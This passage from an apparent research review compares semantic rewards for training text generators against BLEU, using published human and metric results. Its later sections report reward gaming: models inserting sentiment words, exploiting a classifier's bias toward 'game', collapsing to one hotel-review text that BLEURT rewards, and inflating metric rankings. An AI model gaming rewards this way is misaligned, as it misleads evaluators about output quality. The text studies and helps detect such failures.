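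In the drug example, changing "approved" to "authorised" in the reference lowers its BLEU score from 1 to 0.60. With the invented distances, the WMD term changes by 0.0013, about 300 times less. The combined reward therefore penalises a harmless synonym by nearly the same amount as BLEU alone.

A larger weight on WMD would help only in some cases. From a weight of about 0.7, the combined reward would rank "the drug was not authorised" above the false sentence. But it would not rank the correct paraphrase above the false sentence at any weight, because BLEU and WMD both rank the false sentence higher.

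Unsmoothed BLEU often gives single sentences a zero, and when the sampled and greedy questions both score zero, it provides no signal for self-critical training. Even a tiny WMD term can matter then, because it can still show which question is closer to the reference. In the drug example, it would favour the paraphrase over the nonsense by about 0.004. This points training in the right direction, but the size of the update depends on the difference in reward, so such cases would have far less influence than those where BLEU differs by 0.1 or more.

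These estimates depend on the scale of the embeddings, and Chen and colleagues' paper doesn't specify which embeddings WMD used. In the *WMD tutorial* for Gensim, a widely used program for computing the distance, rescaling the embeddings to length 1 reduces the distance between the sentences about Obama and the president from 3.37 to 1.02.

Gong and colleagues report still larger distances, from 0.90 to 1.66 after division by length. A weight of 0.1 would turn these into a reward term of about −0.09 to −0.17. But training responds to differences between outputs, and the average distances of their three systems differed by at most 0.57 in any one transfer direction. That difference becomes 0.06 with a weight of 0.1, or 0.29 with the weight of 0.5 that they used, so WMD could well have influenced the style models even if it hardly affected the question models.

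Dividing by length also creates a loophole. Under Kusner and colleagues' definition, the weights in a text add up to 1, so WMD is already an average and doesn't grow with length. Writing the whole question twice leaves each word's share, and so the WMD, unchanged, but it doubles the length and halves the penalty. BLEU prevents this in Chen and colleagues' reward because repeated n-grams lower its precision. They mention repeated words as a main source of grammatical errors, but the WMD term is probably too weak to be the cause, and question generators often repeated words anyway.

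### Other attempts

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Answer-driven Deep Question Generation based on Reinforcement Learning*, used the same two rewards to generate harder questions that require information from two documents. They found it difficult to balance the scales of BLEU and WMD in one sum, so they alternated between training on each. Some updates therefore depend on WMD alone, although the size of those updates still depends on WMD's scale.

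Adding reinforcement learning to Wang and colleagues' basic model raised BLEU-4 from 15.81 to 16.21 and METEOR from 19.07 to 19.86, but left ROUGE-L almost unchanged, at 37.24 and 37.26. METEOR gives credit for synonyms, so we would expect it to rise if WMD had helped. But the rise is weak evidence, because METEOR also rewards exact matches and the researchers didn't test the two rewards separately. Five people preferred the complete system's questions to those of earlier systems, but the complete system also had two new components for handling the answer.

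In 2019, Clark, Celikyilmaz and Smith made a more direct comparison using a related measure, sentence mover's similarity, which they designed for texts several sentences long. It moves sentence embeddings as well as word embeddings. They trained a summariser with it as the reward and reported better results than with ROUGE, in both automatic and human evaluations. This suggests that a distance between embeddings can be a useful reward for summaries, but it doesn't show that adding a little WMD to BLEU improves generated questions.

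*Exploring Question-Specific Rewards for Generating Deep Questions* (2020) shows why it matters to test each reward separately. It examined rewards for fluency, relevance and answerability (whether a question can be answered). Training on these rewards generally raised the automatic scores, but only rewards that agreed well with human judgment, such as relevance, improved the questions, and the answerability reward made them worse.

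## Do later semantic rewards produce better text?

Word mover's distance uses the same embedding for a word wherever it occurs and compares texts only by their individual words. Researchers have since trained text generators on three other kinds of semantic reward. One compares whole-sentence vectors, another matches words by their meaning in context, and the third is a neural network trained on human ratings. Training on these rewards usually raises scores on semantic metrics. People have also noticed improvements, but less consistently, and many recent results rely only on metrics.

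### How each design credits a paraphrase

In *Beyond BLEU*, Wieting, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2019) proposed a reward called SimiLe for training translation models. It turns each sentence into a vector by averaging the embeddings of its words and word pieces. The similarity of two sentences, SIM, is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way.

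The embeddings come from training on 16.77 million pairs of English paraphrases. For a sentence s, its paraphrase s′ and a different sentence t, the loss is:

loss = max(0, δ − cos(s, s′) + cos(s, t))

The loss reaches zero once s is closer to its paraphrase than to t by a margin δ. The program makes the task harder by choosing as t the sentence most similar to s among many others. This training can bring "regulators refused to license the medicine for under-twelves" close to "the drug was not approved for children under twelve".

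When Wieting and colleagues used SIM alone as the reward, nothing stopped the models from writing long sentences and repeating words. Writing a sentence twice doesn't change its average vector at all. A penalty for long outputs only made the models favour short ones, so the final version penalises any difference in length:

LP = e^(1 − max(r, h) / min(r, h))

SimiLe = LP^α × SIM

The length of the reference is r, and the length of the output is h. The exponent α, either 0.25 or 0.5, softens the penalty. An output twice or half as long as the reference keeps 78% of its similarity score at the lower setting and 61% at the higher.

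An average of word vectors ignores word order, and one short word may barely change it. If the nine words of the drug reference had unrelated vectors of equal length, dropping "not" would still leave a cosine of 0.94 and a SimiLe score of 0.91 with α at 0.25. In real embeddings, training on paraphrases tends to give longer vectors to words that matter for meaning, but the design doesn't guarantee that "not" will be one of them.

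BERTScore compares individual words, using BERT to give each one a vector that depends on its sentence. It finds the most similar reference word for every word in the output, and the average of these similarities is the precision P. Doing the same for every word in the reference gives the recall R, and the usual score is 2PR / (P + R). Matching "medicine" with "drug" therefore gets much of the credit of an exact match. In the false sentence that leaves out "not", every remaining word has a close match, and the missing word accounts for only one ninth of the recall. Context may lower the score a little further, since "approved" has a somewhat different vector after "not".

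Learned metrics such as BLEURT and COMET are trained to score text, instead of matching words by a fixed rule. BLEURT starts from BERT and learns first to predict automatic scores, including BLEU and BERTScore, for artificial examples, and then to predict people's ratings of translations from WMT. BLEURT compares the output with a reference, while COMET also uses the source sentence. COMETKiwi, a relative of COMET, uses only the source and the output, so it can't give a good translation a lower score for differing from a particular reference. A learned metric could penalise a missing "not" heavily, but only if its training data contain enough mistakes of that kind.

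### Partial credit and the training signal

When BLEU gives a good paraphrase and nonsense the same score, as in the drug example, the model can't learn from the comparison which is better. A reward that gives partial credit can score the paraphrase higher long before the model produces any of the reference's longer phrases, so the model can improve in small steps.

Wieting and colleagues took the eight best candidate translations of each German sentence and compared the scores of every pair. Smoothed BLEU gave different scores to the two translations in 85.1% of pairs, and SimiLe did so in 99.0%. The average difference was only slightly larger with SimiLe, 4.8 points against 4.3, so the main benefit is that fewer pairs tie. After one pass through the training data, the model trained on SimiLe had a BLEU score of 28.10, compared with 27.63 for the model trained on BLEU.

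The model trained on SimiLe gained more from longer lists of candidates for each sentence than the model trained on BLEU did. The researchers had expected the BLEU model to catch up, since a longer list should contain more variety.

Finer distinctions are useful only if they are mostly right. On WMT data from 2015, the rank correlation with human ratings of single sentences was 0.58 for SIM, 0.59 for METEOR, and 0.13 for BLEU. METEOR, which credits stems and synonyms, was therefore already as good at this as SIM, which uses sentence vectors, and both were much better than BLEU.

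### SimiLe against BLEU

Wieting and colleagues trained models to translate four languages into English, first by likelihood and then by minimum risk training with either BLEU or SimiLe as the reward. They kept a likelihood term in the loss because SIM is a weak measure of fluency. SimiLe training raised BLEU more than BLEU training did in all four languages. For German, BLEU rose from 27.52 to 28.28 with SimiLe training and to 27.95 with BLEU training.

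Translators then rated 200 sentences per language from 0 to 5 for how well they conveyed the information in the reference.

| Source language | Likelihood only | BLEU reward | SimiLe reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Czech | 0.98 | 0.90 | 1.02 |
| German | 0.93 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Russian | 1.22 | 1.21 | 1.31 |
| Turkish | 0.98 | 1.03 | 0.78 |

SimiLe beat BLEU by a statistically significant margin for German and Russian, and narrowly missed significance for Czech. Its advantage over likelihood training was significant only for Russian. For Turkish, it did significantly worse than both alternatives because the model produced repetitive text. Turkish also had the weakest starting model, and Wieting and colleagues suspect that SimiLe needs a starting model of some minimum quality.

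The ratings are low throughout, averaging about 1 out of 5, which means that most translations lost most of the content. Each model learned from fewer than 300,000 sentence pairs. SimiLe may help a weak system get the main words right but not improve a strong one much.

The SimiLe-trained models were better than the BLEU-trained ones at producing the right numbers, names and nouns, but no better with words like "the". Their F1 score for numbers was about 1.5 points higher on a scale of 0 to 100. For the reference "We're making the city liveable", the BLEU-trained model wrote "We make the City of Life Life", while the SimiLe-trained model wrote "We make the city viable", which scored 3. Favoring important words could also backfire. For the reference "Prof. Dr. Caglar continued", the SimiLe-trained model got the name right but wrote "There are no Dr. Caglar", which scored 0.

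### BLEURT as a reward

*Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics* (Shu, Yoo and Ha, 2021) trained larger translation models with BLEURT as the reward. For each sentence, the model produced ten candidates by beam search. Training raised the model's score for the candidate with the highest BLEURT rating and lowered its score for the one with the lowest, until the gap between the model's two scores was wide enough. Training on only two candidates saves memory, which matters when the reward is a large network.

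BLEURT scores rose clearly, while BLEU fell in three of the four languages tested. For these three, online workers compared the new translations of 50 sentences per language with those of the likelihood-trained model. Three workers judged each pair, and the majority decided. The last two columns give the percentages of sentences on which the BLEURT-trained model won and lost.

| Source language | BLEU before | BLEU after | BLEURT before | BLEURT after | Adequacy, won–lost | Coverage, won–lost |
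|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 30.21 | 28.94 | 0.167 | 0.195 | 21–19 | 23–12 |
| Russian | 34.20 | 33.07 | 0.086 | 0.155 | 26–19 | 25–18 |
| Japanese | 28.81 | 20.75 | 0.154 | 0.202 | 26–29 | 22–20 |

Coverage means how much of the source's information survives. Workers didn't need to know the source language, so most could judge coverage only from the reference. The BLEURT-trained model won more often than it lost in all three languages. For Japanese, BLEU fell by eight points but the workers saw hardly any difference, which is good evidence that a large drop in BLEU need not mean worse translations.

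Across the three languages, the BLEURT-trained model won on coverage in 23% of cases and lost in 17%, a difference of about nine sentences out of 150. Chance could easily produce that difference in so small a sample, so the improvement in coverage is not the clear sign that Shu and colleagues call it.

They also trained models on smoothed BLEU, and these did at least as well against the likelihood-trained models as the BLEURT-trained ones did. The BLEU-trained models won on coverage by 22% to 16% and on adequacy by 26% to 16%, whereas the BLEURT-trained models were almost level on adequacy, at 24% to 22%. In direct comparisons, BLEURT training slightly beat BLEU training on adequacy and coverage overall, but for German it lost on coverage by 20% to 25%. So the ratings don't show that a learned metric made a better reward than BLEU, even though it agrees better with human judgment.

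The researchers also read 40 translations that BLEURT rated much higher than the original model's and BLEU rated lower. They thought 25 were better, 10 about equal and 5 worse. This suggests that BLEURT is often right when the two metrics disagree strongly, but the researchers were judging their own method.

### Translation with large language models

Later researchers moved from BLEURT to COMET and related metrics. In a typical study, *Fine-Grained Reward Optimization for Machine Translation using Error Severity Mappings* (2024) compared BLEU with XCOMET as the reward for a translation-focused language model and found XCOMET better, as measured by COMET-22. Because COMET-22 and XCOMET belong to the same family, they are likely to share some mistakes.

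In *MT-R1-Zero*, Feng, Cao and colleagues (2025) made a more informative comparison. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5, an open language model with 7 billion parameters, on about 13,000 examples of translation between English and Chinese. The model wrote out some reasoning before its translation, and the reward was BLEU, COMETKiwi or the sum of the two.

| Reward | English–Chinese BLEU | COMETKiwi | XCOMET | Chinese–English BLEU | COMETKiwi | XCOMET |
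|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 31.14 | 63.38 | 69.83 | 18.23 | 68.27 | 84.99 |
| BLEU | 40.11 | 64.57 | 70.21 | 23.56 | 65.35 | 82.12 |
| COMETKiwi | 23.07 | 72.07 | 79.37 | 16.62 | 71.66 | 86.07 |
| Both | 40.97 | 69.43 | 76.36 | 23.98 | 70.81 | 86.17 |

Training on BLEU raised BLEU a lot, but it barely improved the semantic scores for translation into Chinese and lowered them for translation into English. Training on COMETKiwi did the opposite. Training on a mixture of the two gave the best BLEU scores in both directions, higher than training on BLEU alone, and kept most of the semantic gain.

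XCOMET is a somewhat independent check because it was not used as a reward in these runs. The semantic and mixed rewards also led to higher XCOMET scores than BLEU on three language pairs that were absent from the training data. The average was 82.4 with COMETKiwi, 82.0 with the mixture and 76.6 with BLEU, compared with 78.5 for the standard instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5. Examples in the paper suggest that BLEU training produces more literal translations and COMETKiwi training freer ones, but Feng and colleagues report only metrics, which can't show which kind a reader would prefer.

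COMET became a reward for translation models that reason before translating, as in *R1-T1* (2025). *DeepTrans* (2025) argues that COMET is a poor measure of literary translation quality, which makes it a doubtful reward for literary work.

Newer systems have tended to combine learned metrics with some measure of overlap with a reference translation. *Omnilingual MT* (2026), which covers 1,600 languages, first tried BLEU and chrF++ as rewards. It ended with a reward that was half chrF++ and half MetricX, a learned metric that predicts professional translators' error scores, and reports the results in XCOMET. *Hunyuan-MT Technical Report* (2025) combines XCOMET with a language model's ratings and a check that important terms match the reference. *HY-MT1.5 Technical Report* (2025), on the successor to Hunyuan-MT, describes a language model that scores accuracy, fluency, consistency and cultural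 fit. *GRRM* (2026) trained a reward model that rates translations in a group against one another, and reports gains in BLEURT, MetricX and an AI judge's scores.

*CAT-Translate* (Jinnai, 2026) used MetricX as the main reward for small Japanese–English models and added BLEU with a weight of 0.1. BLEU was meant to reward exact technical terms and keep training from over-optimising MetricX. On business, legal, medical, financial and patent texts, the largest model had the highest average BLEU score of the systems tested, 37.7, but an AI judge ranked it sixth.

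Neither ranking is decisive. BLEU was part of the reward, which favours Jinnai's models. The AI judge gave full marks to a rival's translation that came with a long explanatory note, which would be a nuisance in practice. Jinnai read samples and considered the largest model's output good, but no outside raters compared the outputs blind.

### Open-ended answers

Matching a reference should be an even worse guide to quality for answers to questions than for translations. An answer to "Why is the sky blue?" can take many more forms than a translation, which has to convey a particular source text.

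In *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, Li, Chang and colleagues (2025) built PrefBERT, a learned metric for open-ended answers. They trained a small network on about 19,000 rated answers to predict the quality of a generated answer, given a reference answer. Its ratings run from 1 to 5 and are rescaled to between 0 and 1.

Li and colleagues used GRPO to train copies of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on four rewards: ROUGE-L, BERTScore, PrefBERT and GRM, a much larger reward model that doesn't use a reference. GPT-4 rated the answers from 1 to 5. Four of the researchers also rated answers to 150 prompts without seeing which model had written each answer. The table gives the published overall human averages and a simple average of the human ratings on the three sets of prompts.

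| Reward | GPT-4 rating | Human rating, published overall | Human rating, average of three sets | Words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 3.59 | 3.21 | 3.27 | 194 |
| ROUGE-L | 3.37 | 3.31 | 3.20 | 182 |
| BERTScore | 3.49 | 3.23 | 3.18 | 180 |
| PrefBERT | 3.98 | 3.36 | 3.55 | 258 |
| GRM | 3.99 | 2.55 | 2.52 | 710 |

PrefBERT has the highest human rating among the trained models, but the size of its lead is unclear. Its published overall rating of 3.36 can't be an average of its ratings on the three sets, which are 3.55, 3.6 and 3.5, so it is either wrong or based on a different set of answers. PrefBERT leads ROUGE-L by a negligible 0.05 on the published overall ratings, or by a fairly solid 0.35 on the ratings for the three sets. The share of answers rated 4 or 5 supports the larger lead, at 51% for PrefBERT and 42% for ROUGE-L.

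The raters might also have recognised some of the models from their formatting. About 81% of the PrefBERT-trained model's answers used headings, lists or similar features, compared with 22% of the ROUGE-L-trained model's. Independent raters would have made the result more convincing.

BERTScore did no better than ROUGE-L here, though the reward rose by 0.25 during training. In the X-ray experiments, training on BERTScore improved clinical accuracy considerably. Radiology reports have fairly fixed content, so words that match the reference in meaning are usually the right ones. But an explanation for a layperson can match the reference's vocabulary and still be vague. Li and colleagues found that the BERTScore-trained model tended to give generic definitions when the prompt asked for something specific.

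GPT-4's ratings differed most from the human ratings on GRM. GPT-4 scored its very long answers highly and people did not, so researchers using only an AI judge would have picked the wrong reward.

### Which gains people have confirmed

Human evaluation supports SimiLe's advantage over BLEU for German and Russian more strongly than any other gain over an overlap reward, although the translation models tested were weak. Human evaluation also supports sentence mover's similarity as a reward for summarization. There are too few human ratings to tell whether BLEURT is a better reward than BLEU, and the size of PrefBERT's gain over ROUGE-L is uncertain.

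*TranslateGemma Technical Report* (Google Translate Research Team, 2026) has the best human ratings of a recent system. The team trained Gemma 3, a general language model, first on translations and then by reinforcement learning. The rewards included MetricX, chrF, a judge of naturalness and AutoMQM, a language model that marks the faulty words in a translation. Training applied AutoMQM's penalties to those words instead of spreading one score over the whole text.

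Professional translators marked the errors in ten language pairs, and the largest TranslateGemma model did better than the Gemma 3 model of the same size in seven. For English to Marathi, the error score fell from 4.7 to 3.1. There was practically no difference in the two pairs translated into German. Japanese to English got worse, from 11.6 to 13.4, because the model mistranslated more names.

MetricX results were more favorable, improving in all 55 language pairs of a separate test set. For English to German, the error score it predicted fell by 27%, while the translators' own error score rose from 2.2 to 2.3. The two evaluations used different texts, but MetricX was also one of the rewards, so its scores deserve less weight. The human ratings also don't show how much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning, because the comparison is with Gemma 3 before any translation training.

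A similar gap appeared at the 2025 WMT competition, where the organisers first ranked systems by a combination of learned metrics and AI judges. Shy-hunyuan-MT came first on that ranking in all but one language pair, but human raters placed it considerably below the best systems (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*). It was still the strongest entry in the category with limits on size and training data. *Hunyuan-MT Technical Report* describes rewards closely related to the ranking metrics. If the competition entry was trained on the same rewards, its automatic scores probably overstated its quality. Kocmi and colleagues note that some entrants had trained directly on one of the ranking metrics. *Mending the Holes* (2026) tries to make such rewards harder to game.

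## Can semantic rewards be gamed too, and how is it detected?

Models can game semantic rewards too, raising the score without improving the text, as they can with overlap metrics. Most of these rewards come from neural networks, which score ordinary text sensibly but sometimes give high scores to text that no person would write. Researchers have found such failures in question writing, style transfer and translation.

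### Questions that only a program could answer

Hosking and Riedel (2019), in *Evaluating Rewards for Question Generation Models*, tried two rewards that don't compare the output with a reference question. The first was the overlap between the intended answer and the answer a question-answering system gave after reading the passage and the generated question. The second was higher when the question's wording was more predictable to a language model.

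Training on both rewards together improved the automatic measures of answerability (the answering system's F1 score, up 2.0 points) and fluency (perplexity, down 16.3). But workers who rated 300 questions from 1 to 5 found them harder to answer and less fluent. A further version added a discriminator, a network that learns to tell generated questions from real ones.

| Questions | Fluency | Relevance |
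|---|---|---|
| Likelihood training only | 3.34 | 3.12 |
| With both rewards | 3.05 | 2.75 |
| With both rewards and a discriminator | 2.89 | 2.82 |
| Reference questions | 4.67 | 4.72 |

In one example, the passage traces Methodist beliefs to the church's founders, "especially john wesley and charles wesley (anglicans)". The intended answer is the two names, and the reference question is "who were two of the founders of the united methodist church?" The model trained only on the question-answering reward wrote "who in anglicans?" The answering system can apparently find the names because "who" calls for a person and "anglicans" comes right after them in the passage, but a human reader would not know what the question means.

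The model trained only on the language-model reward wrote "according to the writings of the church's founders" and then repeated the phrase. Repetition is easy to predict, so it lowers perplexity.

Combining the question-answering and language-model rewards partly offsets the flaws of each. Training on the question-answering reward alone raised F1 by 3.9 points but also raised perplexity by 226, which the language-model reward would have penalised heavily. Training on both avoided these extremes, but the model still wrote "who are the writings of the church's founders?", a grammatical question that makes no sense.

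The question-answering score correlated with human ratings of relevance at 0.439, and the language-model score correlated with ratings of fluency at 0.355. Both scores were good at identifying the very worst questions but poor at separating mediocre questions from good ones. They could therefore steer a model away from the very worst questions but gave it little further guidance.

*Exploring Question-Specific Rewards for Generating Deep Questions* found a broadly similar reward that did help. Its relevance reward came from a classifier trained to tell real questions from spoiled ones. Some spoiled questions belonged to a different document, and others had one name swapped for another. Question generators often mention names that aren't in the document, so this reward penalised a common and serious fault.

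The answerability reward measured how confident an answering system was in its answer, whether or not the answer was right. Raters judged the questions for 200 documents without knowing which model had written each one.

| Training | Fluency (1–5) | Relevance (1–3) | Answerable (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 3.98 | 2.77 | 67 |
| Relevance reward | 4.24 | 2.83 | 70 |
| Answerability reward | 3.82 | 2.63 | 46 |
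| Fluency, relevance and answerability rewards | 4.10 | 2.72 | 53 |

Training on the answerability reward made the answering system more confident, but people judged fewer of the questions answerable. The share of questions asking "what year" rose from 11.2% to 45.0%. Many questions in the answering system's training data asked about dates, so it had probably learned to be confident whenever a question asked for a year. For example, this question about a book received a high answerability reward: "The Worst Journey in The Worst Journey was born in what year?" BLEU-4 rose slightly, from 13.46 to 13.95, so it did not reveal the problem.

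The paper recommends checking how well a reward agrees with human ratings before training on it. This takes little work and would have counted against the answerability reward, which was typically low for both answerable and unanswerable questions. But the check isn't enough, because Hosking and Riedel's rewards correlated moderately with human ratings and training on them still made the questions worse. Ratings of existing outputs also can't cover the strange questions a model writes only after training.

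### One word at the front

Liu, Neubig and Wieting (2020), in *On Learning Text Style Transfer with Direct Rewards*, trained GPT-2 to switch reviews between negative and positive. A classifier rewarded the new style, and SimiLe rewarded similarity to the input. On Yelp reviews, one version of the model learned to put a strongly positive or negative word at the front and leave the rest almost unchanged. The classifier assigned 95.2% of its outputs to the target style. When the researchers deleted the first word of each output, the figure fell to 58.4%.

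The similarity rewards encouraged this trick. The table shows two ways of making "this was my first stop in looking for a wedding dress" positive, and how similar each result is to the original, from 0 to 100. SIM is SimiLe without the length penalty.

| Change | BLEU | SIM |
|---|---|---|
| Add "great" at the front | 91.2 | 95.2 |
| Replace "first" with "best" | 64.8 | 81.9 |

Replacing "first" gives the better rewrite, but adding "great" scores higher on both measures. Changing a word in the middle breaks several of the original n-grams, while adding one at the front leaves them all intact. SIM penalises the change in the middle less than BLEU does, and Liu and colleagues saw more outputs like the one with "great" when they used BLEU as the content reward.

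A language model's fluency score wasn't enough to stop the trick, because one odd word has little effect on the perplexity of a whole sentence. Liu and colleagues therefore added a discriminator and updated it throughout training to distinguish the generator's outputs from real reviews. With the discriminator and a fluency reward, style accuracy was 94.2%, and removing the first word lowered it only to 88.2%. The discriminator probably worked better here than in Hosking and Riedel's experiment because it could easily learn that real reviews seldom start this way, whereas the faults in generated questions are more varied.

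On Amazon reviews, the model exploited a bias in the classifier's training data. The word "game" occurred 7,548 times in negative sentences and 58 times in positive ones, so the classifier treated it as a sign of a bad review. To make "i made beef bolognese in the oven and it turned out wonderfully" negative, the model replaced "oven" with "game". It used "game" 291 times while rewriting 500 positive reviews.

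The classifier put 83.2% of this model's outputs in the target style, but only 43% of rewrites by people. Liu and colleagues then tried a second classifier, based on BERT, which also scored the gaming model highest, at 70.4%, and the human rewrites at 51.3%. Changing the type of network didn't remove the bias because both classifiers had learned from the same reviews.

Updating the classifier during training reduced the problem. The model then used "game" 26 times, and its measured accuracy fell to 62.2%. Tag&Gen, an earlier system, had a measured accuracy of 79.9%, but people rated its change of style slightly lower, at 1.98 out of 3 compared with 2.09 for the new model.

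### One translation for everything

*BLEURT Has Universal Translations* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2023) used minimum risk training to tune translation models on several metrics. An English-to-German model trained on BLEURT began to produce the same German text for unrelated sentences. The text praises a hotel's location and staff, and contains the non-word "hilfehilfsbereit", roughly "help-helpful". Two nearly identical versions of it made up 1,075 of the 3,003 test translations.

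BLEURT gave this text high scores whatever the reference was. The text scored 0.87 against the reference "123", 0.90 against "a" and 0.83 against "May the sunshine always be with you." The hotel text therefore earns a high reward for every source sentence, while a good translation earns one only for the sentence it translates. Each time the model samples the hotel text, training makes it more probable for that source, and can make it more probable for others too.

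Training on BARTScore, which rates a text by the probability a language model assigns it, had a similar result. A German-to-English model produced "Mallorca!" over and over. Such repetition is very easy to predict, like the repeated phrase about the church's founders.

The WMT data used to train the English–German models contain many hotel reviews, which probably made the hotel text easy for the model to produce. Yan and colleagues suspect that BLEURT also scores this text highly because of such data, since its training examples come partly from translation corpora.

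The other metrics made the failure obvious. COMET rose along with BLEURT earlier in the run, but by the time BLEURT had risen by 15%, COMET had become negative and BLEU had dropped to zero. But researchers normally keep the version of a model that scores best on the training metric, which here was the collapsed one.

BLEURT training didn't cause this collapse when translating into English, and COMET rose as well. Shu and colleagues, who trained only on translation into English, also got usable output, though they used a different version of BLEURT. A reward can therefore work well in one language and fail completely in another.

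Yan and colleagues tried two remedies. The first gave likelihood training 40% to 60% of the weight in the loss. The second combined BLEURT with BERTScore or COMET, so that a text had to score well on two metrics at once. They measured the variety of the outputs by their entropy. The collapsed model's entropy was 6.58 bits, equivalent to choosing evenly among about 96 sentences. With either combination of metrics, it was 11.55 bits, which means nearly all 3,003 translations were different.

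These remedies also kept the other metrics steady or raised them, but Yan and colleagues didn't ask people to rate the translations. They acknowledge that comparing metrics can't reveal a flaw that all the metrics share.

Combining rewards can also fail if one of them dominates. *MO-GRPO* (2025) describes translation models trained with GRPO on two scores, BLEURT and TRank. TRank fluctuated more than BLEURT, so it had more influence on training. In one test of translation into Chinese, about 69% of the outputs weren't in Chinese. A modified method that balances the two rewards reduced this to 5.6%. According to an AI judge, ordinary GRPO with these rewards improved one model, Qwen, but led to clear gaming in another, Llama.

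### Why a related metric is also inflated

*Adding Chocolate to MINT* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "metric interference" for evaluating a system with a metric that has influenced its output, or with a related metric. Training a system on a metric, or using the metric to select its outputs, favours texts that the metric overrates. Evaluating with the same metric overrates those texts again, so the system scores better than it should. A second metric avoids this only if it makes different mistakes. Learned metrics often have similar architectures and learn from similar human ratings, so they share some of their mistakes.

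Pombal and colleagues studied the gaming of semantic metrics without using reinforcement learning. A translation model generated 20 Chinese candidates for each English sentence, and a metric selected one. The table compares the selected translations with those from greedy search. Higher scores are better, except for MetricX, where lower is better.

| Selection | BLEU | COMET | BLEURT | XCOMET | MetricX |
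|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (greedy search) | 44.46 | 87.22 | 72.89 | 87.27 | 1.40 |
| By COMET | 40.21 | 88.38 | 72.55 | 87.95 | 1.30 |
| By BLEURT | 39.14 | 87.06 | 74.33 | 87.61 | 1.29 |

Selecting translations by COMET raised the COMET score by more than a point, and XCOMET and MetricX improved too. Those two improvements may not be independent confirmation, because part of them could come from mistakes the metrics share with COMET. BLEU fell by four points, but this doesn't show whether the translations got worse, because freer wording lowers BLEU even when the translation is good.

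AI judges had the same problem. When a judge called Prometheus was used to select Chinese-to-English translations, the average Prometheus rating rose from 3.54 to 4.06, while the COMET score fell from 81.58 to 80.78.

Human ratings from the 2024 WMT contest confirmed that using COMET to select translations distorts their COMET scores. One entry that did this came first in the automatic ranking in all 11 language pairs, but not in the human rankings.

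Pombal and colleagues then tested which metric best matched the human ratings in comparisons between this entry and other strong systems. They calculated the confidence that one system was better than another, both from each metric's scores and from the human ratings, and measured how closely the two agreed, with 1 as perfect agreement. COMET scored 0.68 and the related metrics XCOMET and MetricX both scored 0.65, so switching to another learned metric didn't help. The overlap metric chrF is much less closely related to COMET, but it scored only 0.46.

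They also proposed replacing the inflated scores with predictions from a program that learns to estimate COMET scores from other metrics, using translations that COMET did not help select. This raised agreement only slightly, from 0.678 to 0.685.

### The gap at WMT 2025

The WMT organisers, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025), warned in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* that their automatic scores might favour systems that use metrics to select their outputs.

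The clearest case was Shy-hunyuan-MT, which led the automatic ranking. Its developers had trained it with GRPO, using XCOMET and a language model's ratings as rewards. The organisers' ranking included a smaller version of XCOMET and ratings by two other language models, so the rewards were closely related to the metrics used to rank it. The table shows some of the language pairs in which it ranked first automatically. Human ratings run from 0 to 100, and the human ranks are ranges because some differences were too small to be certain.

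| Translation from English into | Shy-hunyuan-MT, human rank | Shy-hunyuan-MT, human rating | Best AI system, human rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 1–4 | 78.7 | 79.4 |
| Chinese | 2–4 | 88.2 | 88.4 |
| Icelandic | 5 | 63.2 | 77.6 |
| Japanese | 8–12 | 79.9 | 85.8 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 11–16 | 3.2 | 77.0 |

The gap varies greatly by language. Raters couldn't separate Shy-hunyuan-MT from the best systems for Italian or Korean. Training on metrics evidently didn't stop it from being good in many languages, but the automatic ranking couldn't show which ones.

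The automatic ranking was badly wrong for Egyptian Arabic. Kocmi and colleagues note that systems often wrote Modern Standard Arabic instead. Metrics that ignore the requested language would probably miss this error, even though it makes the translation nearly worthless for the task. The error is a milder form of the failure in *MO-GRPO*, where most outputs were in the wrong language.

Kocmi and colleagues say only that the choice of rewards may explain the gap. Other systems also fell in the human ranking, and at least some of them had used metrics for training or selection. But the contest didn't include a version of Shy-hunyuan-MT trained without these rewards, so its results can't show how much of the gap the rewards caused.

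### How well the checks work

The easiest check is to test on a metric that wasn't used in training. This exposed the hotel text immediately, because BLEU and COMET fell sharply while BLEURT rose. It works less well for subtle gaming, because a related metric may share the error, and an unrelated one such as BLEU or chrF may be too inaccurate to judge between good translations. *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* (2025) sensibly uses both kinds of metric. It selects translations with one version of COMETKiwi, tests them on five other metrics, including BLEU and chrF++, and adds a human evaluation for English to Japanese. The XCOMET result deserves less weight than the other four because XCOMET is closely related to COMETKiwi.

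Independent tests may become harder to arrange. The WMT (2026) metrics contest uses machine translations as references after people edit them or programs select and check them. If one of those programs is a learned metric, its biases could affect both the reference and the score.

Blind human evaluation is the strongest check, and WMT (2026) still uses it for translation systems, but it is slow. In the 2025 contest, rating each English-to-Japanese system took more than nine hours, with 378 passages at about 89 seconds each. Researchers can do this for a few finished models, but not for the thousands of outputs a model generates during training.

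Human ratings are also noisy. When several WMT raters judged the same English-to-Chinese passages, the correlation between their scores was only 0.23. For Serbian, some raters seem to have marked every word as wrong because a translation used the Latin alphabet instead of Cyrillic, yet their scores for such passages ranged from 10 to 90. Raters also need the source or a reliable reference. Without one, someone who reads "the drug was approved for children under twelve" can't tell whether the translation is accurate.

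Targeted tests can find errors of this kind. A researcher can take a correct translation and make two copies, deleting "not" from one and changing "approved" to "authorised" in the other. A sound metric should lower the score much more for the first. The same test works for changes such as "twelve" to "seven" or one drug's name to another's. Yan and colleagues cite a 2022 case study by Amrhein and Sennrich, who used COMET to choose among candidate translations and found it insensitive to numbers and names. WMT's contest for metrics also includes "challenge sets" of deliberately difficult examples.

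Targeted tests only catch flaws that somebody has thought to look for, and few people would think to test BLEURT on a garbled hotel review. Yan and colleagues found this flaw by training a model on the metric and reading its output. Such training is a useful way to test a metric even if nobody intends to use the model.

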